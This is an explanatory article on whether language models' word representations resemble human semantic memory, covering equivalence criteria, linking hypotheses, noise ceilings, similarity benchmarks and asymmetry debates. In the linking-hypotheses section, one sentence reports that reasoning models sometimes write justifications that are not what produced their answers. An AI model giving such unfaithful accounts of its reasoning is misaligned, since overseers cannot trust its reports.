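# Judging whether a language model's semantic representations are psychologically plausible

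## What psychological plausibility means and how it could be tested

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict words by training on very large collections of text. To predict well, it has to store information about each word, and since the 1990s psychologists have asked whether that information resembles what people know when they know a word's meaning. A semantic representation is whatever a person or a model stores and uses as the meaning of a word or sentence. A model's semantic representations are psychologically plausible if they, or the processes that work on them, are similar enough to the human ones to serve as a serious hypothesis about people. Many researchers use "cognitively plausible" to mean the same thing.

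It is hard to say when a model is "similar enough" to people. In *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist, and Gregory Murphy, a psychologist who studies concepts, argued that the language models of the day were fairly good at predicting which words people judge similar, but fell short as theories of word meaning. A reviewer of the article, which later appeared in *Psychological Review*, asked what kind of performance would convince them that a model's semantic representations are psychologically plausible. They answered that there is "no firm criterion" for such a judgment. They expect no computational model to give a full account of human word meaning in the foreseeable future, so they ask only that a model work in a way plausibly similar to people and perhaps teach psychologists something. They suggest testing whether the model makes the kinds of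 mistakes people make, and whether the things people find difficult are also difficult for the model.

Neither test has a threshold for passing. Lake and Murphy do not say how many shared mistakes would be enough or which mistakes count for more. A model could also pass one test and fail the other. Their main worry was that text-trained models leave out whole areas of language use. They list five things people do with words, such as describing a scene in front of them, that any theory of meaning has to support.

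Researchers who model how children learn language have run into the same difficulty. *Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition* (2023), a survey of programs that learn to sort words into nouns, verbs and so on without labeled examples, concludes that it is hard to develop a specific, objective criterion for which of two models is more plausible. Without one, researchers often prefer the simpler learning algorithm, but the survey warns against rejecting complex algorithms on intuition alone.

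### Representation, processing and learning

The claim that a language model is psychologically plausible can be about representation, processing or learning, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for another. The representation claim is that the model stores meanings in a form functionally similar to the one people use. The processing claim is that the model uses those meanings in ways and steps similar to people's when it reads a sentence or answers a question. The learning claim is that the model acquired its meanings the way people do.

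Lake and Murphy concentrate on representation and call the learning claim both stronger and more implausible. One of the models they examined, for example, learned from 630 billion words of web text. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) contrasts training on large, static collections of text with human learning, which happens through interaction with other people and under biological constraints. But the representation claim could be true even if the learning claim is false, because a model could learn very differently from people and still end up with human-like representations.

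Representation and processing are harder to separate. Kumar (2020), in *Semantic memory*, a review of models of how people store general knowledge, asks researchers to keep accounts of the two distinct, and an example in the review shows why. In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed a representation in which concepts form a network, with *canary* linked to *bird* and *bird* linked to *animal*. They added a process in which hearing a word activates its place in the network, and the activation spreads along the links until it reaches the answer. Together, the two predicted that people take longer to confirm sentences such as "a canary is a bird" when more links separate the concepts. The model could not explain why people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is. Researchers could not tell from this failure alone whether the representation or the process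 was wrong. In 1975 Collins and Elizabeth Loftus changed the representation by letting links differ in strength.

### Word vectors, next-word prediction and surprisal

Language models represent words as lists of numbers, known as word vectors or embeddings. Distributional models learn word meanings from the surrounding words, based on the idea that words with similar meanings occur near similar words. In Kumar's example, *ostrich* and *egg* may become related because they often occur together, while *ostrich* and *emu* may become related because they occur with the same other words.

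Suppose a program counts how often three words appear near *drink*, *cup* and *road* in a small collection of text, and gets these invented numbers:

| | drink | cup | road |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| coffee | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| truck | 2 | 1 | 11 |

Each row is a word vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. To get it, multiply the two rows entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors (the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries):

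cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For *tea* and *coffee* this gives (48 + 48 + 0) / (10 × 10) = 0.96. For *tea* and *truck* it gives (16 + 6 + 0) / (10 × 11.2), or about 0.20. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors with nothing in common.

Real models use compressed or learned vectors instead of raw counts. Latent Semantic Analysis, which Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais published in 1997, started from a table of which words occur in which documents, drawn from 4.6 million words of text, and compressed it so that each word had only a short vector. Later models adjust the vectors while learning to predict missing words. The individual numbers in such a vector have no readable meaning, so researchers compare vectors with each other. In a typical result from BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in blanks, Lake and Murphy found a cosine of 0.40 between *dolphin*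 and *mammal*, 0.32 between *dolphin* and *fish*, and 0.45 between *dolphin* and *fishes*. Whether BERT places dolphins closer to mammals than to fish therefore depends on which form of the word is used.

Current chat models learn mainly by predicting what comes next. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Given the text "She stirred her coffee with a", the model starts with one stored vector per token and passes the vectors through many layers, each of which adjusts every vector using the earlier words. In "She swims toward the bank", these adjustments should move the vector for *bank* toward the riverside and away from the financial institution. The last token's adjusted vector then yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax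 formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary held only *spoon*, *finger* and *pencil*, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. In training, an algorithm compares the probabilities with the word that actually followed and changes the model slightly to make that word more probable. Companies usually train chat models further on sample answers and human ratings, so a chat model's replies reflect more than next-word prediction.

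Surprisal turns these probabilities into a measure of how unexpected a word is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability of the word in its context:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

With the numbers above, *spoon* has a surprisal of about 0.2 bits and *pencil* about 4.6 bits. If the context were "She couldn't find a spoon, so she stirred her coffee with a", *pencil* should become more probable and its surprisal should fall. A word's surprisal depends on both its context and the model used to compute it.

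### Weak and strong equivalence

A language model could match people's answers to every question and still arrive at them differently. In 1984 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a distinction that psychologists still use. Two systems are weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent when they also do so by the same steps on the same representations. Pylyshyn's definition of strong equivalence also requires the two systems to share the same basic operations, as two computers might run one program in one programming language. The textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* (Dawson, 2022) explains the distinction with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by fitting the user's sentences into templates and building replies from them. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, did not mean it to understand anything, yet he had trouble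 persuading some users that it wasn't human.

AI agents can match people's scores on a task while going about it differently, so comparing scores alone can miss the difference. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and to AI agents running on three leading models of 2025. On 13 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell people from agents on those 13 tasks. Using only the scores, it reached 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With measures of how each participant went about the task, such as whether they stuck with an option after it was rewarded, it reached 0.88. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human. The agents also saw screenshots and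 sent back commands, so part of the gap may come from how software handles a web page and have little to do with thinking.

Researchers disagree about how much equivalence a plausible model needs. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, think Pylyshyn's standard of "strong" equivalence is too strict, because a neural network trained on text is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain and doesn't need to. They rename his standard "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser match on seven features of how people work at problems, such as revising after a failed attempt. Their test case is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices better than models built for the individual tasks. But Richardson and colleagues call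 it at most weakly equivalent to human cognition, in part because it often still fits people's choices when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading.

*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) goes further by imagining a demon, named after Pylyshyn, that can write down exactly what procedure a participant follows in any experiment. Across the 160 experiments, the demon would write many different procedures for people but the same one for Centaur each time: read a text about someone doing an experiment, and predict its next token. For Centaur, all 12,720 possible pairs of experiments would therefore come out identical. The argument carries weight against the claim that Centaur covers 160 different tasks in the way people do, but it depends on how detailed the demon's descriptions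 are. All human tasks would look alike too if they were described only as neurons passing signals to neurons, and what happens inside Centaur between reading and predicting may well differ from one experiment to another.

Most researchers use "psychological plausibility" to mean something between the two kinds of equivalence. It requires more than matching outputs but far less than an identical program running on identical hardware.

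### Three kinds of evidence about the steps

Nobody can observe the steps of human thought directly. Pylyshyn proposed three kinds of evidence for inferring them, and Dawson illustrates each with classic experiments.

Relative complexity evidence concerns which problems are harder. If a model works the way people do, the order of problems from easy to hard should be the same for both, whether the researcher measures difficulty by time or by accuracy. Saul Sternberg's memory experiments of the 1960s illustrate this kind of evidence. Participants memorized a short list, saw one further item, and said as quickly as they could whether it had been on the list. They could have checked every item before answering or stopped at the first match. Both procedures always give the right answer, so the answers can't distinguish them, but they predict different response times. Someone who stops at a match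 checks only about half the list on average when the answer is yes, so each extra item on the list should add half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no". Someone who always checks every item should slow down equally for both, as Sternberg's participants did.

Error evidence concerns which mistakes a system makes, as well as how many. In an experiment by Dawson and Richard Harshman, people who saw letters briefly mistook E for F or L more often than the reverse. A recognizer that collects a letter's strokes one by one and sometimes misses one would make the same pattern of errors, since an E with a stroke missing can look like an F. In a case closer to word meaning, John Bransford and colleagues found in 1972 that people will wrongly recognize a sentence they have never seen if it means the same as one they read earlier. A system that stored exact wording would not make that mistake, which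 suggests that long-term memory keeps the meaning.

Intermediate state evidence is evidence about the stages a system passes through between question and answer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had people think aloud while solving puzzles. One puzzle was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit, D is 5, and the solver has to work out the other letters. From one participant's remarks, Newell and Simon mapped 238 successive states of knowledge and extracted 14 rules for moving between them. They ran the rules as a computer program, which accounted for about 80 percent of the map. The result covers only one person and one puzzle, and the rules came from the same remarks that the program had to match. Still, it is a rare case of comparing a model with a human mind state by state.

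Lake and Murphy's two tests are error evidence and relative complexity evidence under different names, and neither corresponds to intermediate state evidence. Even if a model did well on all three, that would show only that it follows similar steps to people, because this evidence is about the algorithm. It would not show whether the basic operations are the same. Dawson says researchers often answer that question with findings from outside cognitive psychology, such as studies of brain damage.

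### Linking hypotheses

Sternberg could compare one set of times with another. A language model produces quantities such as cosines, not reaction times in the human sense, so a researcher comparing it with people has to assume that some quantity in the model corresponds to some human measurement. This assumption is called a linking hypothesis. Shah and Varma (2025) collect the common linking hypotheses in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*.

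Researchers compare cosine similarity with several kinds of human behavior. People regard a robin as a better example of a bird than an ostrich, and a researcher can test whether a model reflects this by checking whether *robin* has a higher cosine with *bird* than *ostrich* does. People also take longer to decide which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are 8 and 9 than when they are 2 and 9. Here researchers usually assume that the more similar the two vectors, the longer people will take. A high cosine therefore predicts a high rating in one study and a slow response in the other. The researcher also has to choose which layer of the model to take the vectors from, and whether to represent the category with the vector for the word *bird* or the average vector of many birds. Some models also split words that people read whole. The Pythia models, for example, break "Nine" into two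 tokens. Shah and colleagues point out that each of these choices can materially change the similarities.

Researchers usually compare surprisal with reading time, assuming that less expected words take longer to read. This works well for much ordinary text, but less well for sentences that mislead the reader, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where most people first take the deer to be what the man hunted. Readers slow down at *ran* more than surprisal predicts, according to studies that Shah and Varma cite. This misfit has at least two possible explanations, and it isn't enough on its own to show which is right. The model may process the sentence unlike a person, or it may process it much like a person while surprisal is the wrong measure to compare with reading time.

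Shah and colleagues think that asking the model the question directly moves the risk elsewhere rather than removing it, even though the model's answer and the participant's are then the same sort of thing. Small changes of wording can change a model's answers, a tendency to say yes can inflate apparent agreement, and some models give answers that aren't among the options. A newer assumption is that the text reasoning models write before answering can stand in for mental effort, so longer text should go with longer human thinking times. The text would supply something like Pylyshyn's intermediate states. But models sometimes justify an answer they had already settled on, or leave out what drove it, and then the written steps are not the ones that produced the answer.

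Shah and Varma argued in 2025 that researchers are justified in using a model to predict human behavior so long as its pattern of performance matches people's under reasonable assumptions, and that prediction matters more than explanation. In the 2026 paper with Alex Warstadt and Michael Frank, they took a stricter position. They treat a close behavioral fit as necessary but insufficient for explanation, and recommend that researchers try several linking hypotheses on the same question and compare several models, including simple statistical ones. The stricter position seems better for claims about representations, because if a simple word-counting program fits the human data as well as a large language model does, the fit cannot be evidence for anything special to the large model.

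### The noise ceiling

Human data are noisy because people disagree about how similar *cup* and *mug* are, and the same person may give a different rating a week later. The noise ceiling is the best fit that any model could reach given this noise. Without it, a correlation of, say, 0.75 between model and human ratings is hard to interpret.

Suppose 20 people rate the similarity of many word pairs, and the ratings of any two of them correlate at 0.5. Averaging cancels much of the individual noise. If the raters are interchangeable and their errors independent, the reliability of the average is

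20 × 0.5 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 0.95

and the highest correlation a model could reach with the average is the square root of that, about 0.98. A model at 0.75 has therefore reached 77 percent of the ceiling. Many researchers prefer to square the correlation, which gives the share of variation that the model accounts for, and on that scale the same model reaches 59 percent of what it could. Both figures are correct, and a reader needs to know which one a paper is giving.

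Two lower figures are easy to mistake for the ceiling. One is the agreement between two individual raters, here 0.5. The other is how well one person's ratings predict the average of the other 19, here about 0.69. The model in the example scores above both, so its author could truthfully write that it predicts the group better than a typical member does, even though it falls well short of the ceiling.

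The calculation also counts every disagreement between people as noise. Shah and colleagues observe that experimental psychology usually does this, while another tradition in the field treats individual differences as something to explain. People can disagree in their ratings because they understand a word differently. If half the raters think of the animal when they see *bat* and *ball*, and the other half think of the sport, the average rating falls in the middle, and a model that reproduced it exactly would match none of the 20 raters.

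## Agreement with human judgments of word meaning

A common way to compare a model with people is to check whether words that people judge similar also have similar vectors. Researchers ask people to rate how similar the words in each of many pairs are, and average the ratings for each pair. They then compute the cosine between the model's vectors for the two words in each pair, and correlate the cosines with the average ratings. Many use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs. It is 1 when the model puts the pairs in the same order as people do, and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

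Models that predate today's language models already did well on this test. A 2019 review by Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli mentions correlations of around 0.8 with human ratings, about as high as human raters' agreement with each other. But Lake and Murphy cite results for GloVe, a word-vector model from 2014, that range from 0.48 to 0.84 depending on the set of ratings. Such a wide spread for one method suggests that the sets don't all measure the same thing.

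### Similarity and association

A cup and a mug are similar because they have much the same shape and use. A car and petrol are not similar, but each brings the other to mind. Psychologists call this link *association* and measure it by giving people a word and asking for the first word they think of. Some researchers use *relatedness* to mean association, and others use it for any connection in meaning, including similarity.

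Confusing two similar things is a much smaller mistake than confusing two associated ones. Lake and Murphy write that one of them has trouble telling SUVs from minivans, but people usually understand him anyway. If he mixed up *SUV* and *wheel*, they would doubt that he knew one of the words.

For years researchers tested models on WordSim-353, whose ratings mixed similarity with association, as Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) pointed out in *SimLex-999*. Raters scored word pairs from 0 for totally unrelated to 10 for very closely related, and were told to count opposites as similar. They gave *coffee* and *cup* a 6.8, higher than their score for *car* and *train*, so a model lost marks if it correctly represented *coffee* and *cup* as dissimilar. One model's correlation with these ratings was 0.71. The average correlation between two raters was only 0.61, and the average rater's correlation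 with the rest of the group was 0.76. These figures don't show that the problem was nearly solved, because neither human figure is the noise ceiling and the ratings mostly measured association.

Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to measure similarity alone. They drew 900 word pairs from a large free-association study, so all were associated to some degree, and added 99 unassociated pairs. Five hundred people recruited online rated the pairs from 0 to 6, with about 50 ratings per pair. The instructions explained similarity in terms of synonyms, with *cup* and *mug* as an example. They described *alligator* and *crocodile* as nearly synonymous, and *car* and *crash* as related but not very similar. Raters also occasionally had to pick the most similar of three associated pairs, such as *bread* and *toast* over *bread* and *butter*.

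A small example shows how association can spoil a model's score. Suppose people order four pairs from most to least similar as cup–mug, car–bike, coffee–cup, lung–disease. A model puts coffee–cup first and keeps the other three in the human order. Spearman's formula uses the difference *d* between the two ranks of each of the *n* pairs:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The differences are 1, 1, 2 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Misplacing one associated pair lowered the model's score from 1 to 0.4, though one mistake would matter far less with hundreds of pairs.

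Every model that Hill and colleagues tested captured association better than similarity. All of them fell well below the average agreement between two SimLex raters, which was 0.67. For 50 raters, the calculation from the previous section gives a noise ceiling of about 0.99. Most of the models' errors came from pairs such as *movie* and *theater*, which are strongly associated but not similar.

Hill and colleagues taught the SimLex raters a particular notion of similarity, using examples and repeated checks to keep them from rating association instead, as the WordSim raters did under vaguer instructions. They also dropped 99 of the 500 raters, at least 93 of them because their ratings agreed too little with everyone else's. A model that blends similarity with association may therefore resemble people who have had no such training. Lake and Murphy still consider the blend a flaw. Knowing that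 *cat* goes with *bowl* does not tell anyone what a cat looks like or which animals to call cats. People can also separate similarity from association when a researcher asks them to, whereas a single cosine gives the same number for both.

### The nearest neighbors of "dog"

Another check needs no ratings. The researcher picks a word, lists the words whose vectors have the highest cosines with it, and looks at what kind of words they are. Lake and Murphy did this for *dog* with several models, including Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), the 1997 model described earlier; CBOW, a simple model that learns word vectors by predicting a missing word from the words around it; and GPT-2, a next-word predictor that OpenAI released in 2019. They took the LSA list from a handbook and made the others themselves.

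| Model | Nearest neighbors of *dog* |
|---|---|
| LSA | barked, dogs, wagging, collie, leash, barking, lassie, kennel, wag |
| CBOW | dogs, puppy, pup, canine, pet, doggie, beagle, dachshund, cat |
| BERT | dogs, cat, horse, animal, canine, pig, puppy, bulldog, hound |
| GPT-2 | dogs, Dog, canine, Dogs, puppy, cat, animal, pet, horse, pup, puppies |

LSA mixes things that resemble dogs with things associated with them, such as kennels and barking, which share few properties with dogs. The later models list almost only dogs and other animals, but their details are still off. BERT places *horse* and *pig* at least as close to *dog* as it places *puppy*. Association also still affects the later models. In both CBOW and BERT, *saddle* is closer to *horse* than some other animals are, including *mule* in CBOW and *zebra* in BERT.

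The better learning method may not explain the improvement, because this CBOW model also learned from more than 100,000 times as much text as LSA. Lake and Murphy mention another CBOW model, trained on film subtitles, whose neighbors for *elephant* were as mixed as LSA's.

A vector for a word in isolation also has to cover all of its meanings at once. Lake and Murphy therefore tested whether BERT's vector for *bank* changes with the sentence. In "She sees the bank", its cosine was 0.73 with *ATM* and 0.61 with *shore*. The figures were 0.51 and 0.74 in "She swims toward the bank", and 0.66 and 0.51 in "She deposits it at the bank". BERT did equally well with *lead*, which can be a metal or an advantage in a game, but GPT-2's vector was closer to the advantage meaning in every sentence, including "She lifted the lead." Lake and Murphy call this an easy test because the vector only has to move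 toward the right meaning, without having to contain the facts that lead is heavy and poisonous.

Nearest-neighbor lists are good for finding gross errors. They are weak evidence that a model agrees with people, because the researcher judges by eye which neighbors are sensible and doesn't compare them with human data.

### Odd-one-out judgments about everyday objects

Rating every pair of words becomes impractical for large vocabularies, since *n* words make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. THINGS, a research database of 1,854 everyday objects, would need about 1.7 million ratings. Odd-one-out judgments make it unnecessary to rate every pair. A person sees three items, such as an owl, a parrot and a tank, and picks the one that fits least. Picking the tank implies that the owl and the parrot are the most similar two of the three. An algorithm can use many such choices to place the objects on a map, putting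 objects that people tend to leave together close to each other. The map gives a distance for every pair, including pairs that no one saw together.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, used such maps to compare 77 language models with people. The human map came from 4.7 million earlier choices by 12,340 people. They selected 128 of the objects and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used the models' answers instead of their internal vectors because there is no general way to tell which part of a model to compare with people, and because this gave people and models much the same test.

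To compare two maps, the researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled one until it lay as close as possible to the other. They then computed

R² = 1 − (squared distances left over) / (total squared variation in the human map)

An R² of 1 would mean that the maps match exactly. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reached 0.492, which leaves about half of the variation in the human map unexplained. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium came second with 0.469, and the lowest score was 0.025. It is hard to say how much of the unexplained half a perfect model could have captured, because the human and model maps came from different algorithms and very different numbers of judgments. The wording of the object list may also have lowered the models' scores. The list puts *mouse* under animals but defines it as the device that moves a cursor, and a model given only the word has no information about which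 meaning to compare with a lion.

Studdiford and colleagues then looked for the features of a model that predicted a good fit. The strongest was instruction tuning, the extra training on sample requests and answers that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These are some of the models for which they tested versions with and without it:

| Model | R² without instruction tuning | R² with it |
|---|---|---|
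| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

Models with wider internal layers also fit human judgments better, as did models that can take in longer texts. The questions were only a line long, so the capacity for long texts probably reflects something else about how companies train newer models. Larger models fit better (r = 0.45), but size didn't improve the prediction once the analysis included the other features. Training on images as well as text didn't improve the fit, and it was associated with a slightly worse fit when the other features were held constant, though the sample had few such models.

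Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings a model's representations closer to people's, but the jump from 0.104 to 0.459 in the same model looks at least partly like a gain in answering questions. A model without this tuning continues a text and may not treat a question as something to answer, so its choices could be close to random even if its vectors for *owl* and *parrot* were excellent. Comparing the model's internal vectors before and after tuning would help to separate the two explanations, but the study deliberately avoided using them.

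Fit also correlated with benchmark scores. Across the models with published scores, the correlation was 0.74 for BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of difficult language and reasoning tasks, 0.71 for MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and 0.68 for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. It was only 0.36 for MuSR, a test of reasoning in several steps. Studdiford and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the task requires both broad knowledge and the ability to use it as instructed. If so, fit depends on more than a model's semantic representations. Benchmark scores are also no substitute for measuring fit, since even BIG-Bench Hard accounts for only about 55 percent of the variance in fit (0.74 squared). All 77 models have publicly available weights and none has more than 42 billion parameters, so we can't tell from this study how well the strongest current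 models would do.

### Concrete and abstract nouns

THINGS contains only objects that one can see or touch. Abstract words such as *justice* are harder to test, and Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) included some in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*. They chose 40 German nouns fairly close in meaning but varied in concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something the senses can perceive. Forty nouns make 9,880 possible trios, and 40 native speakers each judged 247 of them.

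When someone picked the odd word out of a trio, the other two words got a similarity of 1, and the two pairs containing the odd word got 0. Each pair of nouns appears in 38 trios, so its human similarity is the average of 38 scores. The researchers correlated these averages with the models' cosine similarities. Comparing two systems through their tables of distances is called representational similarity analysis, and it works even when the systems have nothing else in common.

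Two older kinds of word vectors, word2vec and fastText, scored 0.53 and 0.51. A large version of BERT scored 0.37, a smaller one 0.24, and GPT-2 0.14. Iaia and colleagues used the vectors that BERT and GPT-2 start with, before any layer has adjusted them to a context, so these scores don't measure what the full models can do.

Next they asked how much of the agreement came from concreteness. Using several hundred other words, they fitted an equation that predicts a word's vector from its concreteness rating, then subtracted the predicted part from the vectors of the 40 nouns. The correlations with people fell by 20.6 percent on average. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity of spelling in the same way never lowered them by more than 7.6 percent.

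Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and models share a representation of concreteness but not of the other features. The claim about concreteness has decent support, but the researchers chose the group of nouns for its wide range of concreteness, which made it likely that concreteness would matter. The features that hardly mattered have little to do with meaning, and few people would pick an odd word out by its length. Something other than concreteness must also account for most of the agreement, because a fall of about a fifth would only reduce a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.40.

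### Judgments that depend on order

Cosine is symmetric: the cosine of *a* with *b* always equals the cosine of *b* with *a*. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human similarity is not. In his best-known example, people find North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. He proposed that people compare features instead of distances:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

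A and B are the sets of features that a person knows for *a* and *b*, and *f* measures how much a set of features counts. Shared features add to similarity, and features that only one item has subtract from it. When α is larger than β, the first item's distinctive features count more than the second's, which makes the formula asymmetric. Suppose someone knows three features that North Korea and China share, one that only North Korea has and six that only China has, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 3 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.9, and that of China to North Korea is 3 − 3 − 0.1 = −0.1. According to Kumar, Tversky's model accounted for asymmetric judgments of words, shapes and letters.

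Thomas Griffiths, Mark Steyvers and Joshua Tenenbaum extended the objection to word association in 2007. People given *stork* say *baby* far more often than people given *baby* say *stork*. A second difficulty was that *asteroid* is strongly associated with *belt*, and *belt* with *buckle*, but *asteroid* has little to do with *buckle*. They argued that in a space, two points that are both close to a third should be fairly close to each other. Their own model represented a word as a set of probabilities over topics, and such probabilities can depend on direction, so the model could reproduce both patterns. *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, by Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths, raises the conflict with human similarity judgments again for vectors that newer methods estimate from very large amounts of text.

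Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2018), in *In defense of spatial models of semantic representation*, replied that the critics had mistaken a measure of distance for a theory of how people produce associations. Free association is something people do with a representation, so a model of it needs a representation and also a process for choosing an answer. They used a simple version of a rule that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, in which each possible answer competes with the others:

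p(target | cue) = cos(cue, target) / Σ cos(cue, word)

The sum runs over the words that compete to be the answer. Three words are enough to show the effect. Let the cosines be 0.4 for *stork* and *baby*, 0.1 for *stork* and *mother*, and 0.8 for *baby* and *mother* (invented numbers). Then

p(baby | stork) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80

p(stork | baby) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33

The cosine between *stork* and *baby* is the same in both lines, but the results differ because *baby* has another close neighbor that competes with *stork*, while *stork* has no close neighbor except *baby*. The imbalance is much greater in a full vocabulary. In BEAGLE, one of the models Jones and colleagues tested, *baby* is the 22nd closest word to *stork*, but *stork* is the 9,279th closest to *baby*.

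They had first published their simulations in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics* (2011). From a large set of word associations, they took 38,740 pairs in which one direction of association was more than ten times as likely as the other, and checked whether the rule predicted the stronger direction. With vectors from BEAGLE, or with a simple count of how often words share a document, the rule did as well as the topic model of Griffiths and his coauthors. With LSA vectors, it did no better than chance.

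The triangle of *asteroid*, *belt* and *buckle* is a weaker objection than it looks. The angle between *asteroid* and *buckle* only has to be no greater than the sum of their angles with *belt*. If *belt* has a cosine of 0.7 with each of the other words, those angles are about 45.6 degrees, so *asteroid* and *buckle* can be 91 degrees apart, with a cosine of about zero. The constraint is demanding only for very close words. If both cosines were 0.9, the third would have to be at least 0.62.

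The reply shows that asymmetric behavior does not rule out a symmetric representation, but it is much weaker evidence that people have one. Guessing that the more frequent word of a pair is the likelier answer predicted the direction of the asymmetries as well as the rule did, without using meaning at all. Jones and colleagues also suggest that LSA might have done well if they had fitted the rule's settings to the data. That may be true, but if the rule is flexible enough to make a poor representation fit the data, a good fit is poor evidence that the representation is right.

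### What a high correlation shows

A high correlation with human ratings shows that a model separates broadly similar from broadly dissimilar things much as people do, but it can hide a lack of finer distinctions. Suppose people rate the similarity of four pairs of things from the same category at 9, 8, 7 and 6, and four pairs from different categories at 3, 2, 1 and 0. A model that gives 1 to every pair within a category and 0 to every other pair captures only the categories, yet its Pearson correlation with the ratings is 0.94. The 128 objects in the study by Studdiford and colleagues include many animals, foods and pieces of clothing, and they noticed that instruction tuning drew the members of each category closer together. Some of the gain in fit may therefore come from sharper categories. Testing only pairs within one category would show whether the model also gets the finer order right.

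Even a correct ranking of word similarities captures only part of what people know about a word. In 1973 Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith turned similarity ratings of mammals into a map whose two main dimensions seemed to be size and how predatory an animal is. Distances on the map helped predict how long people took to confirm sentences such as "All bears are mammals". Lake and Murphy object that nobody could use such a map to identify an animal described only as mid-sized and moderately predatory. But people can name a drawing of a lone sheep at once because they know what sheep look like.

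The correlation is even weaker evidence of how people reach their judgments, because researchers compute it from the finished ratings. In the SimLex survey, people rated pairs in groups of six or seven, which Hill and colleagues kept small because raters had to compare all the pairs in a group with one another. A cosine involves only one pair. Both methods can still put the pairs in the same order, and so could Tversky's comparison of features.

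Psychologists have run into this problem with a related task, in which people name as many animals as they can in a limited time. As Kumar recounts, Thomas Hills and colleagues explained the timing of the answers in 2012 as a search through BEAGLE's vectors, similar to the way animals forage for food. In 2015, Joshua Abbott and colleagues showed that a random walk along a network of word associations could produce the same pattern. Johnathan Avery and Michael Jones built both kinds of model from the same text in 2018 and found that both could explain the data, although the foraging model did better than several versions of the random walk. Their comparison used the timing of people's answers, which a list of average similarity ratings doesn't include.

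## Using words as people use them, and consistently

Lake and Murphy use a family dinner to show that people do more with words than judge that *knife* is closer to *dagger* than to *spoon*. Someone says "That knife is dirty", which describes a scene. They then ask for a butter knife because they want to spread butter, choosing words to serve a goal. To bring one, another person has to understand *butter knife*, which combines two concepts. And if a parent tells the children that forks go on the left, the children may change their beliefs about forks.

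Lake and Murphy require a theory of word meaning to support five abilities: describing scenes, choosing words to serve goals, following instructions, combining concepts in new ways, and changing beliefs when told something. They don't claim the list is complete. A model with all five abilities might still not understand words as people do, but a model that lacked even one would fall far short. The model needs representations that would let it describe the world and act on it if an engineer connected it to a camera or a robot arm, but it doesn't need to be connected to either.

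Lake and Murphy worry more about missing abilities than about errors. They treat both errors and better-than-human performance as signs that a model differs from people. But a captioning program that mislabels some photographs at least contains a proposal about how people get from a scene to a word, and its mistakes can show where the proposal is wrong. A model that only relates words to other words contains no such proposal, and scoring better on word similarity wouldn't add one. The argument's weakness is that engineers can add an ability without making the model's representations any more human, so meeting the five requirements is much weaker evidence for a model than failing one is against it.

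### What the models of 2020 could do

Lake and Murphy tested scene description with a program that writes captions for photographs. It had learned from about 1,600 scenes with suitcases and 2,750 with umbrellas, and it captioned similar photographs well. But it described a blue car with its hood open as having a suitcase on top, and it mistook a dresser with open drawers for luggage. They also collected photographs of animals using leaves and flowers as umbrellas and gave them to an object recognizer with 1,000 labels, among which *umbrella* had a median rank of 181. People might not call a leaf an umbrella unprompted either, as Lake and Murphy admit, but they would surely see that the word fits.

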